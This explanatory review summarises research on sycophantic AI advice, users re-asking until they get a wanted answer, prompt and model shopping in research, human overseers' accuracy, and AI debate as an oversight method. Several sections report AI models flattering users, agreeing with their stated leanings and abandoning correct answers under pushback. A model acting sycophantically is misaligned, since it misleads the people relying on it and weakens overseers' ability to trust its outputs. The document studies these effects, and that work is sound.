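The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean, the gap should grow.

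| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning groups (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, but people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no AI. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this effect almost disappeared, but people ended up no further apart than those who had no AI.

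Convergence was at least marginally significant in ten of the 30 decisions. The gap grew significantly in only one, a question about the price of coffee. With 30 tests at that threshold, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the AI would widen the gap. The survey mentioned sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have encouraged that answer.

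The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the three decisions with only two options, anything that makes people choose more randomly will make the groups' choices more similar. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how certain people were, the overall effect fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Randomness can't explain the whole effect, though, because answers also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

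### Why the two results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming AI with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison was between an ordinary chatbot and no chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, people's average belief that they were right was roughly 5.2 after talking to the affirming AI and 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. We don't know what the average would have been without any AI, so the affirming AI could have made people more sure they were right, the disapproving one could have made them more self-critical, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

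The nearest equivalent in Conlon and Schwardmann's data is the comparison between their two chatbots, in which the more sycophantic one left opposite-leaning groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart. In both studies, people ended up closer to their original view when the AI affirmed them more. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is relevant to a developer deciding how critical a chatbot should be, while Conlon and Schwardmann's is more useful to someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all.

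The situations also differ. Someone describing a quarrel controls what the AI learns about it and has a reputation to defend, whereas someone allocating money between two funds has little reason to care which answer is right. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions were mostly about sharing small sums with strangers. They acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved.

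According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues found that conversations with standard models did not change people's attitudes on four polarised political issues, although models explicitly told to flatter or challenge people sometimes did.

Cheng and colleagues mostly measured people's views of themselves and their intentions, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann measured their choices. More similar choices aren't always better. Two people with different attitudes to risk should invest differently, so an AI that leads them to invest more alike may serve one of them badly.

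Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result by arguing that a slanted adviser can still be informative. Even with the ordinary chatbot, 38% of the arguments supported the other side, and some replies included a fact or a correct number. People who expect flattery can also allow for it. If someone usually hears about 62% of arguments in their favour, 50% suggests that their case is weak and 77% suggests that it is strong. A chatbot that is more sycophantic than people expect would therefore mislead them, as the second chatbot seems to have done.

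People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, which fits this account. But frequent users differ from others in many ways, and the researchers did not directly test whether people were correcting for flattery.

### Do people want an AI that agrees with them?

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the AI that affirmed them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. The researchers worry that training models on users' ratings will make the models more sycophantic.

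Again, the comparison was with an AI that disapproved of the user. Later studies suggest that people want agreement only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. They measured how often each version agreed with users' stated opinions, and how often it answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly challenged it.

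| | Objective | No instructions | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with users' stated opinions | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Right after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version with no instructions. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no instructions.

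Rejecting the objective version would have made people less accurate on factual questions, because it was much less likely to change its answer when challenged. In these tasks, however, the version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less sure of their opinions. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone undetected.

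Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. On average, about 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic one, but this difference was only marginally significant. Together, the three studies suggest that people dislike an AI that is more critical than they are used to, but gain little from one that is more flattering.

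People are already used to sycophantic AI. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024.

People don't seem to seek out AI mainly for reassurance. When participants in an experiment could choose which decisions to discuss with a chatbot, they were more likely to pick complex ones and ones with a correct answer, and less likely to pick moral ones. But the experiment only measured preferences between tasks. People defending their own decisions may behave differently, and they can keep asking if they don't like the first answer.

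An adviser can also agree with a person's values while disagreeing with their decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested this with 121 people in the US and UK. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure what each person valued, then used the results to build three AI advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. For example, a person who cares most about family might have to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One adviser might recommend family time because children need their parents there. Another might recommend it because turning down this promotion keeps the person free for a better offer later. A third might recommend the promotion because the money would help the family.

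Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. They chose it 40% of the time, about 8 points more often than the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision, and 10 points more often than the adviser that matched only the expected decision.

This is evidence that people will listen to disagreement when it starts from something they care about, but the preference was mild. Two of the three advisers recommended the expected decision, and participants chose one of those two 60% of the time, compared with 67% if they had picked at random. The researchers inferred the expected decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposing recommendation.

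The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Their choices shifted by about 13 percentage points towards the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. They were also more reluctant to use any adviser when it would have a larger role. They chose no adviser 12% of the time for a task where the AI would only give advice, and 38% of the time for one where it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the pattern makes sense because people can reject advice they disagree with and may not be able to undo an agent's actions.

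## Do people keep asking until they get the answer they wanted?

Someone who doesn't like an AI's answer can ask again, reword the question or try another model. Each can be reasonable, because the first answer may have been a fluke, the question may have been unclear, or another model may be more accurate. Re-asking becomes answer shopping when a person stops as soon as they get the answer they wanted, uses it and ignores the earlier ones.

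Someone honestly checking an answer would ask again whether or not they liked it, and take every answer into account. Someone shopping for an answer asks again only after an unwelcome one, then presents the welcome answer as if it were the only one they got. Either might ask five times, so the number of questions doesn't show who was shopping.

### How much is an approval worth?

Suppose a company uses an AI to review contracts, and the AI approves 90% of sound contracts and 20% of faulty ones. A single approval is then evidence that a contract is sound, because the AI is 4.5 times as likely to approve a sound contract as a faulty one (0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5).

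Now suppose an employee who wants the contract approved asks up to five times and stops at the first approval. A faulty contract has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing all five reviews, so it has a 67% chance of being approved at least once. A sound contract almost always gets an approval. An approval is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for a sound contract as for a faulty one, even though the AI and the contract haven't changed. Asking five times and going with the majority instead makes an approval stronger evidence that the contract is sound than a single review would. The last column of the table assumes that 20% of all contracts are faulty.

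| Rule | Sound contracts approved | Faulty contracts approved | Evidence for soundness | Share of approved contracts that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 5% |
| At least one approval in two tries | 99% | 36% | 2.75 to 1 | 8% |
| At least one approval in five tries | Nearly 100% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 14% |
| At least one approval in ten tries | Nearly 100% | 89% | 1.1 to 1 | 18% |
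| Majority of five | 99% | 6% | 17 to 1 | 1% |

Asking even once more after a rejection does noticeable damage. If an employee never rechecks approvals, their checks can only turn rejections into approvals, though the employee might think of this as double-checking.

A complete record would solve much of the problem. Each approval multiplies the odds that the contract is sound by 4.5, and each rejection divides them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Four rejections followed by an approval favour the contract being faulty by about 910 to 1. A manager who sees all five answers should be almost certain that something is wrong, even if the employee stopped asking as soon as the AI approved. If the manager sees only the last answer, they would count it as favouring a sound contract by 4.5 to 1.

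These figures assume that runs are independent given the case, meaning that one answer doesn't help predict the next once we know whether the contract is sound or faulty. But real models often repeat their errors. If the AI always gave the same answer to the same contract, asking again would change nothing, and every rule in the table would favour soundness by 4.5 to 1. Suppose instead that it always repeats itself on half of all contracts and gives independent answers on the other half. Getting at least one approval in five runs would then favour soundness by 2.2 to 1, and getting a majority of approvals would favour it by 7.3 to 1. A more consistent AI gives shoppers less to gain from repeating a question, but it also makes honest re-asking less useful.

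Shoppers can also object to an answer instead of repeating the question. Suppose that when the employee objects, the AI reverses its rejection of 60% of faulty contracts and 90% of sound ones. It would then approve 68% of faulty contracts after at most one objection (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), about the same share as if the employee had made up to five fresh attempts on each contract.

When the answer is a number, asking repeatedly and keeping the answer you prefer turns random variation into bias. In the earlier example, an AI's estimates were right on average and had a standard deviation of 6. Someone who wants a high figure and takes the highest of five such estimates will get one that is about 7 too high on average. Averaging across many people wouldn't remove this error if they all wanted a high figure.

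### What would a direct test need?

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether people keep asking AI until they get the answer they want. Researchers would need to know which answer each person wanted, let people ask any model, in any words, as often as they liked, and record every answer and which one each person used.

A study should separate the answer people want from the answer they expect. Someone who expects a "yes" and gets a "no" has a good reason to ask again, because the disagreement is some evidence that the adviser is wrong. Researchers could randomly assign each person a bonus for a final answer of either "yes" or "no", so that what people want doesn't depend on what they believe. If 40% of people then asked again after an unwelcome answer and 15% after a welcome one, the 25-point gap would measure the effect of the preference, and the 15% would reflect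 ordinary checking.

Existing studies have only some of these features. Usage logs show people asking freely, but don't record what they hoped to hear. Experiments on dishonesty give people a known motive, but only one piece of advice.

### How often do people ask again?

*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analysed four weeks of logs from an AI tool that programmers at Google used to edit selected code with short instructions. The tool has a retry button. Out of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7% repeated the previous prompt exactly, within ten minutes and in nearly the same place in the code. In rare cases, a programmer sent the same prompt up to 13 times.

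After rejecting an edit, programmers most often started typing (33.5% of next actions). The second most common action was another request to the AI (24.3%). Even after accepting an edit, they made another request for the same part of the code 11.9% of the time, though some of these requests were probably for a new task.

Nam and colleagues interpret repeated requests as a sign that programmers are struggling to get what they need, and other results support this. The researchers looked at the code programmers eventually wanted and inferred which details their prompts had left out. Adding those details fixed about 60% of the unsatisfactory edits. Many of these programmers had therefore given too little detail and had a good reason to ask again.

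Programmers also usually want code that works, and they can test it. When people can recognise the right answer and that is the one they want, it makes sense to stop once they get it. Stopping there becomes a problem when someone wants a particular conclusion and can't or won't check it, as with the employee who wants a contract approved. The 7% is therefore evidence that people press the button again, but not that they do so until they get a conclusion they already favour.

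In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations that US users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. The conversations were about money and health, where people are more likely to have a stake in the answer. The researchers counted a prompt as a repeat if its wording was similar enough to that of any earlier prompt in the conversation, and treated repeats as a sign that the user was having difficulty. The odds of a repeat were more than twice as high for requests for complex financial research, and about 1.6 times as high for requests to analyse the user's own finances.

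People might also hope for a particular answer to these questions, so the pattern could reflect shopping for that answer or the difficulty of the questions. The measure can't separate the two. It counts a long prompt with one number changed as a repeat, although the user may be asking something new, and it misses someone who completely rewords a question to get a different verdict.

People can also push back without repeating themselves. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable answers or recommendations from several chatbots. Users visibly questioned the AI in 28.7% of these replies, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing the answer. The questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned the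 AI in more than 70% of those replies. Conversations about technical problems were more likely to be in this group (14%) than those about writing (5%).

A user may dispute several answers in a row to make the AI give in, or because the AI keeps making real mistakes. Users disputed an answer 24.6 percentage points more often if they had disputed the previous one than if they had accepted it. About three quarters of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so most of it reflects differences between conversations, such as how many mistakes the AI made or how demanding the user was. The logs don't show which answer the user wanted or which they finally used.

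Logs like these also don't record when people take a question to a different service. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a small pilot study, found that 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up prompt. It lists switching tools, giving up and continuing as options after a poor answer, but doesn't count how often people switched. One participant stopped because further troubleshooting felt like too much work. Fatigue probably limits shopping for answers too, although less so when asking again takes a single click.

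### Getting the wanted answer the first time

People may not need to ask twice if their first question already points to the answer they expect. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, on how people look for information. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated their beliefs about it and wrote a search term. People who thought the food was healthier tended to write terms that leaned towards its benefits (a correlation of 0.34).

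Only 8% said they had chosen a term to confirm their belief, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. This suggests that much one-sided questioning is unintentional, although people may underreport looking for confirmation because few would want to admit it. The correlation was weaker, between 0.13 and 0.24, for topics the researchers chose, such as nuclear energy and crime rates. Most people's search terms on those topics were neutral.

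The wording of a query affected what people believed after reading the answer. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". The answers mentioned the other side, but the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy ended up half a standard deviation apart. The differences for gas prices and crime rates were about as large. The experiment used GPT-3.5, and a newer model might give more similar answers to the two queries.

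In later studies, giving people broader results led them to update their beliefs more. This is hard to explain if most of them were determined to hear one answer. The finding suggests that many people who receive one-sided advice would accept the other side if they saw it, unlike someone who sees both sides and discards one.

For an overseer, though, the two habits can have similar results. If a leading question makes the AI in the contract example approve 95% of sound contracts and 40% of faulty ones, up from 20%, a single approval is only about 2.4 times as likely for a sound contract as for a faulty one. The overseer would find one question and one answer in the log, with no sign of shopping.

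### Do people use advice that suits them?

The best evidence that people treat welcome and unwelcome advice differently comes from experiments on lying for money. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), people played in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the result, and the second then did the same. If they reported the same number, both earned money, and higher numbers paid more. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people played alone, and each point on the die was worth 50 pence, though only one in ten players was paid.

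Nobody else could see the die, so the researchers couldn't tell who had lied. But honest reports should average 3.5, and a higher average shows that some people in the group lied. Before reporting, some participants read a text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. The table shows the average roll reported by participants who received AI advice or no advice.

| | Playing in pairs, GPT-2's advice | Playing alone, GPT-J's advice |
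|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4.22 | 3.98 |
| Advice to be honest | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Advice to be dishonest | 4.99 | 4.59 |

Advice to lie increased lying in both experiments, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Advice written by people produced the same pattern, and telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no difference. In the second experiment, 21% of people reported a six without advice, compared with 22% after the AI advised honesty and 32% after it advised dishonesty. If everyone had reported honestly, about 17% would have reported a six.

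Honest advice had less room to lower reports, because reports without advice were only 0.48 above the honest average in the second experiment. The margin of error also allows for a drop of roughly 0.3, which would have removed more than half of that excess. The results show that the two kinds of advice had unequal effects, but they don't prove that honest advice is useless.

Dishonest advice seems to have worked partly as an excuse. In the second experiment, people who knew the source of their advice rated overstating the roll as more justifiable after dishonest advice (41 out of 100) than after honest advice (28). Yet they mostly held themselves, not the adviser, responsible for what they reported.

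If people follow only the advice that suits them, the effects of inconsistent advice won't cancel out. If half of the players in the second experiment had gotten the AI's honest advice and half its dishonest advice, the average report would have been about 4.3, compared with 3.98 without advice, even though nobody asked twice. If players could ask again, those who first got honest advice could keep asking until they found an excuse to be dishonest. We don't know how many would, because each person in these experiments received one piece of advice. The experiments also used GPT-2 and GPT-J, very old models that the researchers had trained on texts by people paid to be persuasive.

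People can pick the advice they prefer even when no money is at stake. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with conflicting passages, some readers said they had chosen the passage that fitted what they already knew. That can be reasonable, since prior knowledge is evidence, but someone who keeps asking until they get the answer they wanted could give the same reason for their choice.

Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) found that people may exploit an AI's failures instead of correcting them, and they call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". Their paper, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, describes a game in which a player decides how much of a sum of 10 to claim at another player's expense. An algorithm also sets an amount, and the player receives whichever is smaller. Players who knew that the algorithm would not restrain them claimed more, although they could have corrected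 it by claiming less.

That conclusion is broader than the game supports, because its players gained directly from a bad decision and many overseers don't. But a salesperson who approves a discount or a manager who reviews their own project may have a similar motive, and they are the people most likely to benefit from asking again. People also like AI that agrees with them, which adds to the temptation but isn't evidence that they act on it.

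### Choosing prompts and models in research

Researchers who use AI to analyse data can also shop for answers, and there are good measurements of how much this could skew their results. Social scientists often have a model label thousands of texts, for example by marking sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then test whether the labels differ between groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos.

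In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and at least five plausible prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with each set of AI labels and compared the conclusions with those from the original labels, most of which came from people. The table shows how often at least one combination of model and prompt led to a particular wrong conclusion.

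| | All 18 models | Seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| Found an effect where there was none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| Missed a real effect | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Reversed a real effect | 68.3% | – |

At least one combination also gave the right conclusion in 96% to 99% of cases. An honest researcher and a dishonest one could both point to a reasonable-looking method, so a reader who saw only the final choice couldn't tell which researcher was honest.

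Researchers can also reach wrong conclusions unintentionally. Picking a plausible combination at random led to wrong conclusions 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest, when hypotheses with and without a real effect were weighted equally. GPT-4o had a false-positive rate of 26%, missed 32% of real effects, and reversed another 4%.

The risk was greatest for borderline results. When a result based on the original labels fell just short of statistical significance, the AI labels produced a significant one nearly 70% of the time. Trying prompts until one gives the wanted result is therefore easiest where the real evidence is least clear, and researchers may also be most tempted to do it there. Adding examples or more detail to a prompt explained almost none of the differences in error rates, so careful prompting offered little protection.

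Shared errors limit what a shopper can do, as they do with panels of models. The seven best models gave false positives about 27% of the time on average, and with five prompts each they offered at least 35 combinations. If those had been independent, at least one would almost always have produced a false effect. In fact, at least one did so 69.7% of the time, roughly what four independent tries would give. Using only strong models therefore makes shopping harder, but it still often works.

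Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so their results show the effect of choosing a model and a prompt, not of rerunning the same prompt. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may make fewer labelling errors. More importantly, the researchers tried all the combinations themselves, so they measured the opportunity to produce a chosen result, not how often other researchers take it.

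Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, call one form of this misuse PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", and warn that researchers might do it without realising. Their opinion paper has no data on how common the practice is. They conclude that researchers should avoid using language models for most data analysis, while Baumann and colleagues recommend using them with safeguards. Both teams advise researchers to register their prompts before they see the results, and Baumann and colleagues add that researchers should report every combination they tried. Like the complete record in the contract example, these rules work because readers can allow for failed attempts only if they know about them.

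### Companies that change auditors

People shopped for opinions long before AI. Companies need an outside auditor to check their accounts, but a company that expects an unfavourable opinion may be able to switch auditors. According to *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses the term "opinion shopping" when a company looks for an auditor who will accept an accounting method that serves the company's aims but may make its reports less reliable.

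*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimates what audit opinions UK companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. It uses this comparison because a company that switches and still gets a bad opinion might have received a worse one from its old auditor. By these estimates, companies would have received less favourable opinions if those that switched had stayed and those that stayed had switched.

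Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, examined auditor dismissals in the US between 1996 and 1998. Companies tended to dismiss auditors who were more likely than their replacements to give an unfavourable opinion. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of dismissals, and that these came later in the reporting period than others. The estimate depends on a statistical model of what would otherwise have happened. The wider evidence is also disputed, and *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* states that earlier research had failed to find successful opinion shopping.

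Switching to get a better opinion can be honest. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined US companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017. Some avoided a "going concern" opinion, a warning that the company may not survive. These companies tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices that gave few false alarms. They later reported higher-quality earnings than companies whose switches had failed. Many may have been avoiding a mistaken warning, much as someone might reasonably ask a second AI model after the first wrongly rejected a sound contract.

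Lennox's 17% is a poor guide to how often people keep asking an AI until they get the answer they want. Changing auditors takes time and money, and investors can see it, whereas asking an AI again takes seconds and may leave no record that anyone else will read. Lennox's method would be easier to apply to AI, though. Researchers can't rerun an audit with the auditor a company dismissed, but they can put someone's original question to the same model a hundred times and see how unusual the answer the person chose was.

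## What makes human oversight of variable AI advice better or worse?

Even overseers who don't shop for answers can do badly, by letting an AI's errors through or by overturning correct outputs. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an overseer overturns 15 of its outputs, of which 10 were right and 5 were wrong. The final decisions are right in 80 − 10 + 5 = 75 cases, so the overseer has lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%.

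This overseer has some ability to spot errors, having overturned 25% of the wrong outputs (5 of 20) and only 12.5% of the right ones (10 of 80). But there are four times as many right outputs to overturn by mistake. If the AI's accuracy is a, overrides raise accuracy only when:

share of wrong outputs overturned / share of right outputs overturned > a / (1 − a)

At 80% accuracy, the overseer would have to be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The table shows the results when the same overseer, who is only twice as likely to do so, works with more and less accurate AIs.

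| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Accuracy after the overseer's changes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 75% |
| 95% | 19 | 84.4% |

An overseer who improves a weak AI's results can therefore worsen a strong AI's results by behaving the same way. But accuracy isn't always the right goal. The 15 overrides in the example are worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than twice as much harm as overturning a right one.

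Oversight quality is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is separate from a general readiness to accept or reject them. A simple measure is the gap between the override rates for wrong and right outputs, here 12.5 percentage points. The gap is zero for someone who accepts everything and averages zero for someone who overrides outputs at random.

Psychologists often use a measure called d′ instead. If an overseer's suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones, d′ is the number of standard deviations between the two peaks. The overseer in the example has a d′ of about 0.5, which is so low that they would do best to overturn almost nothing. With a d′ of 2, an overseer who chose the best threshold would overturn 62% of the wrong outputs and 4.5% of the right ones, for an accuracy of 89%. If the same overseer lowered the threshold enough to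 overturn 90% of the wrong outputs, they would also overturn 24% of the right ones, and accuracy would fall to 79%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

### Splitting advice into parts

Overseers might spot more errors if they could see when the assessments behind an AI's advice conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had non-professional experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high.

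Everyone saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Some people also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. Some saw written explanations. The researchers chose cars for which the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

| | Overall verdict only | With partial verdicts | With an explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
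| Followed the AI when it was right | 68% | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56% | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| Gap between the two (points) | 12 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Final decision was right | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

The last row is what Mishra and colleagues call appropriate reliance. It rose by 5 points from the simplest display to the fullest, but the gap hardly changed. People became more willing to follow the AI without getting better at telling good advice from bad. This raised their accuracy because the AI was right more often than they were. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the fullest display would have raised accuracy from 55.8% to just 56.4%.

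Across all four displays, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They overturned a right verdict in 20.8% of decisions and a wrong one in 9.7%, so they introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. Every group scored below the 75% it would have reached by always following the AI.

Explanations significantly raised accuracy in a planned one-sided test, but partial verdicts did not. There was no clear sign that the two features worked better together than separately.

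When the partial verdicts agreed with each other, showing them increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference to either figure.

The researchers made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not its partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants didn't know this and got no feedback that could have shown them. Agreement may well predict accuracy in other systems, although one model can also make the same error in both verdicts. The conflicts had less effect here than in Lee and colleagues' experiment with contradictory passages, perhaps because the AI still gave one overall verdict that seemed to resolve them.

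### Explanations and wrong advice

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five online hiring experiments with 1,403 people. Each person read 16 résumés and decided whether the applicants met a list of criteria for a job at a car company. Most also received advice, which was right 75% of the time. In the first two experiments, the researchers attributed the advice to either a colleague or an AI, and this attribution made little difference.

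The table shows how often people made the right decision. For the last three experiments, the figures for right and wrong advice combine people who saw an explanation with people who didn't.

| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human resources staff | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| Students, highlighted words as explanation | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
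| Same, with no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Students, bar charts as explanation | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 10 points or more in every experiment. The human resources staff, who had three years' experience on average, did no better than students. The staff accepted 71% of right recommendations and 44% of wrong ones. This 27-point gap was about twice the one in the used-car experiment, but the staff would still have been right more often by following every recommendation.

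Neither kind of explanation significantly helped people catch wrong advice. The bar charts should have made this easy because they showed how fully the applicant met each criterion. If every bar was full and the AI still called the applicant unsuitable, something had to be wrong. But participants who received wrong advice with a bar chart were more confident in their decisions than people who received no advice. Cecil and colleagues tested explanations only on students, so experienced recruiters might use them better.

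### Evidence from doctors

Radiologists can also follow wrong suggestions on tasks they know well. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
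|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop in accuracy includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help from right ones, so it is larger than the harm alone. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

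Training seems to make a difference in breast imaging too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written cases, residents with more training had about 90% lower odds of accepting an AI's estimate too readily. The simulation included only 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

Results from practice are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare visits to specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. However, similar notes don't show whether the doctors would have caught an error, and they could mean that the doctors ignored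 useful advice.

### Two AIs that argue opposite answers

An AI's answers to the same question may happen to conflict from run to run, but on some questions they don't. AI debate creates conflict deliberately by having two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question while a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

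Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that must argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The table shows how often human judges in two recent studies were right before and after hearing the arguments.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Claims about COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
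| Little-known science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the COVID-19 results. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, who took part in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The AIs, both GPT-4o, could cite reference sources, and participants could question them over three rounds. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with a single adviser among people with mainstream views, and 5 points higher among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics could be due to chance.

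Much of debate's advantage over a single adviser came from judges whose first answer was right. When a single adviser argued against a right first answer, only 49.3% of judges were still right at the end. In debates, another AI defended the right answer.

This comparison favors debate, because real advisers are usually right more than half the time. The detailed results of Rahman and colleagues imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, judges would do as well with a single adviser as with a debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, judges would be right about 82% of the time. Debate is therefore most attractive when nobody knows how reliable or honest a single adviser would be.

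The results on science and technology come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The judges were not experts, and about half held a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge in the debate group read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns per side. The AIs had no special access to the answer or to a hidden text, unlike in some earlier experiments.

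The 16-point gain was statistically significant, but these judges started below 50%, so a debate that just confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With so few judges, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy between the groups could also be due to chance.

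Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than having judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, it rose from 46% to 65%. In groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An organisation could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to review, although a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

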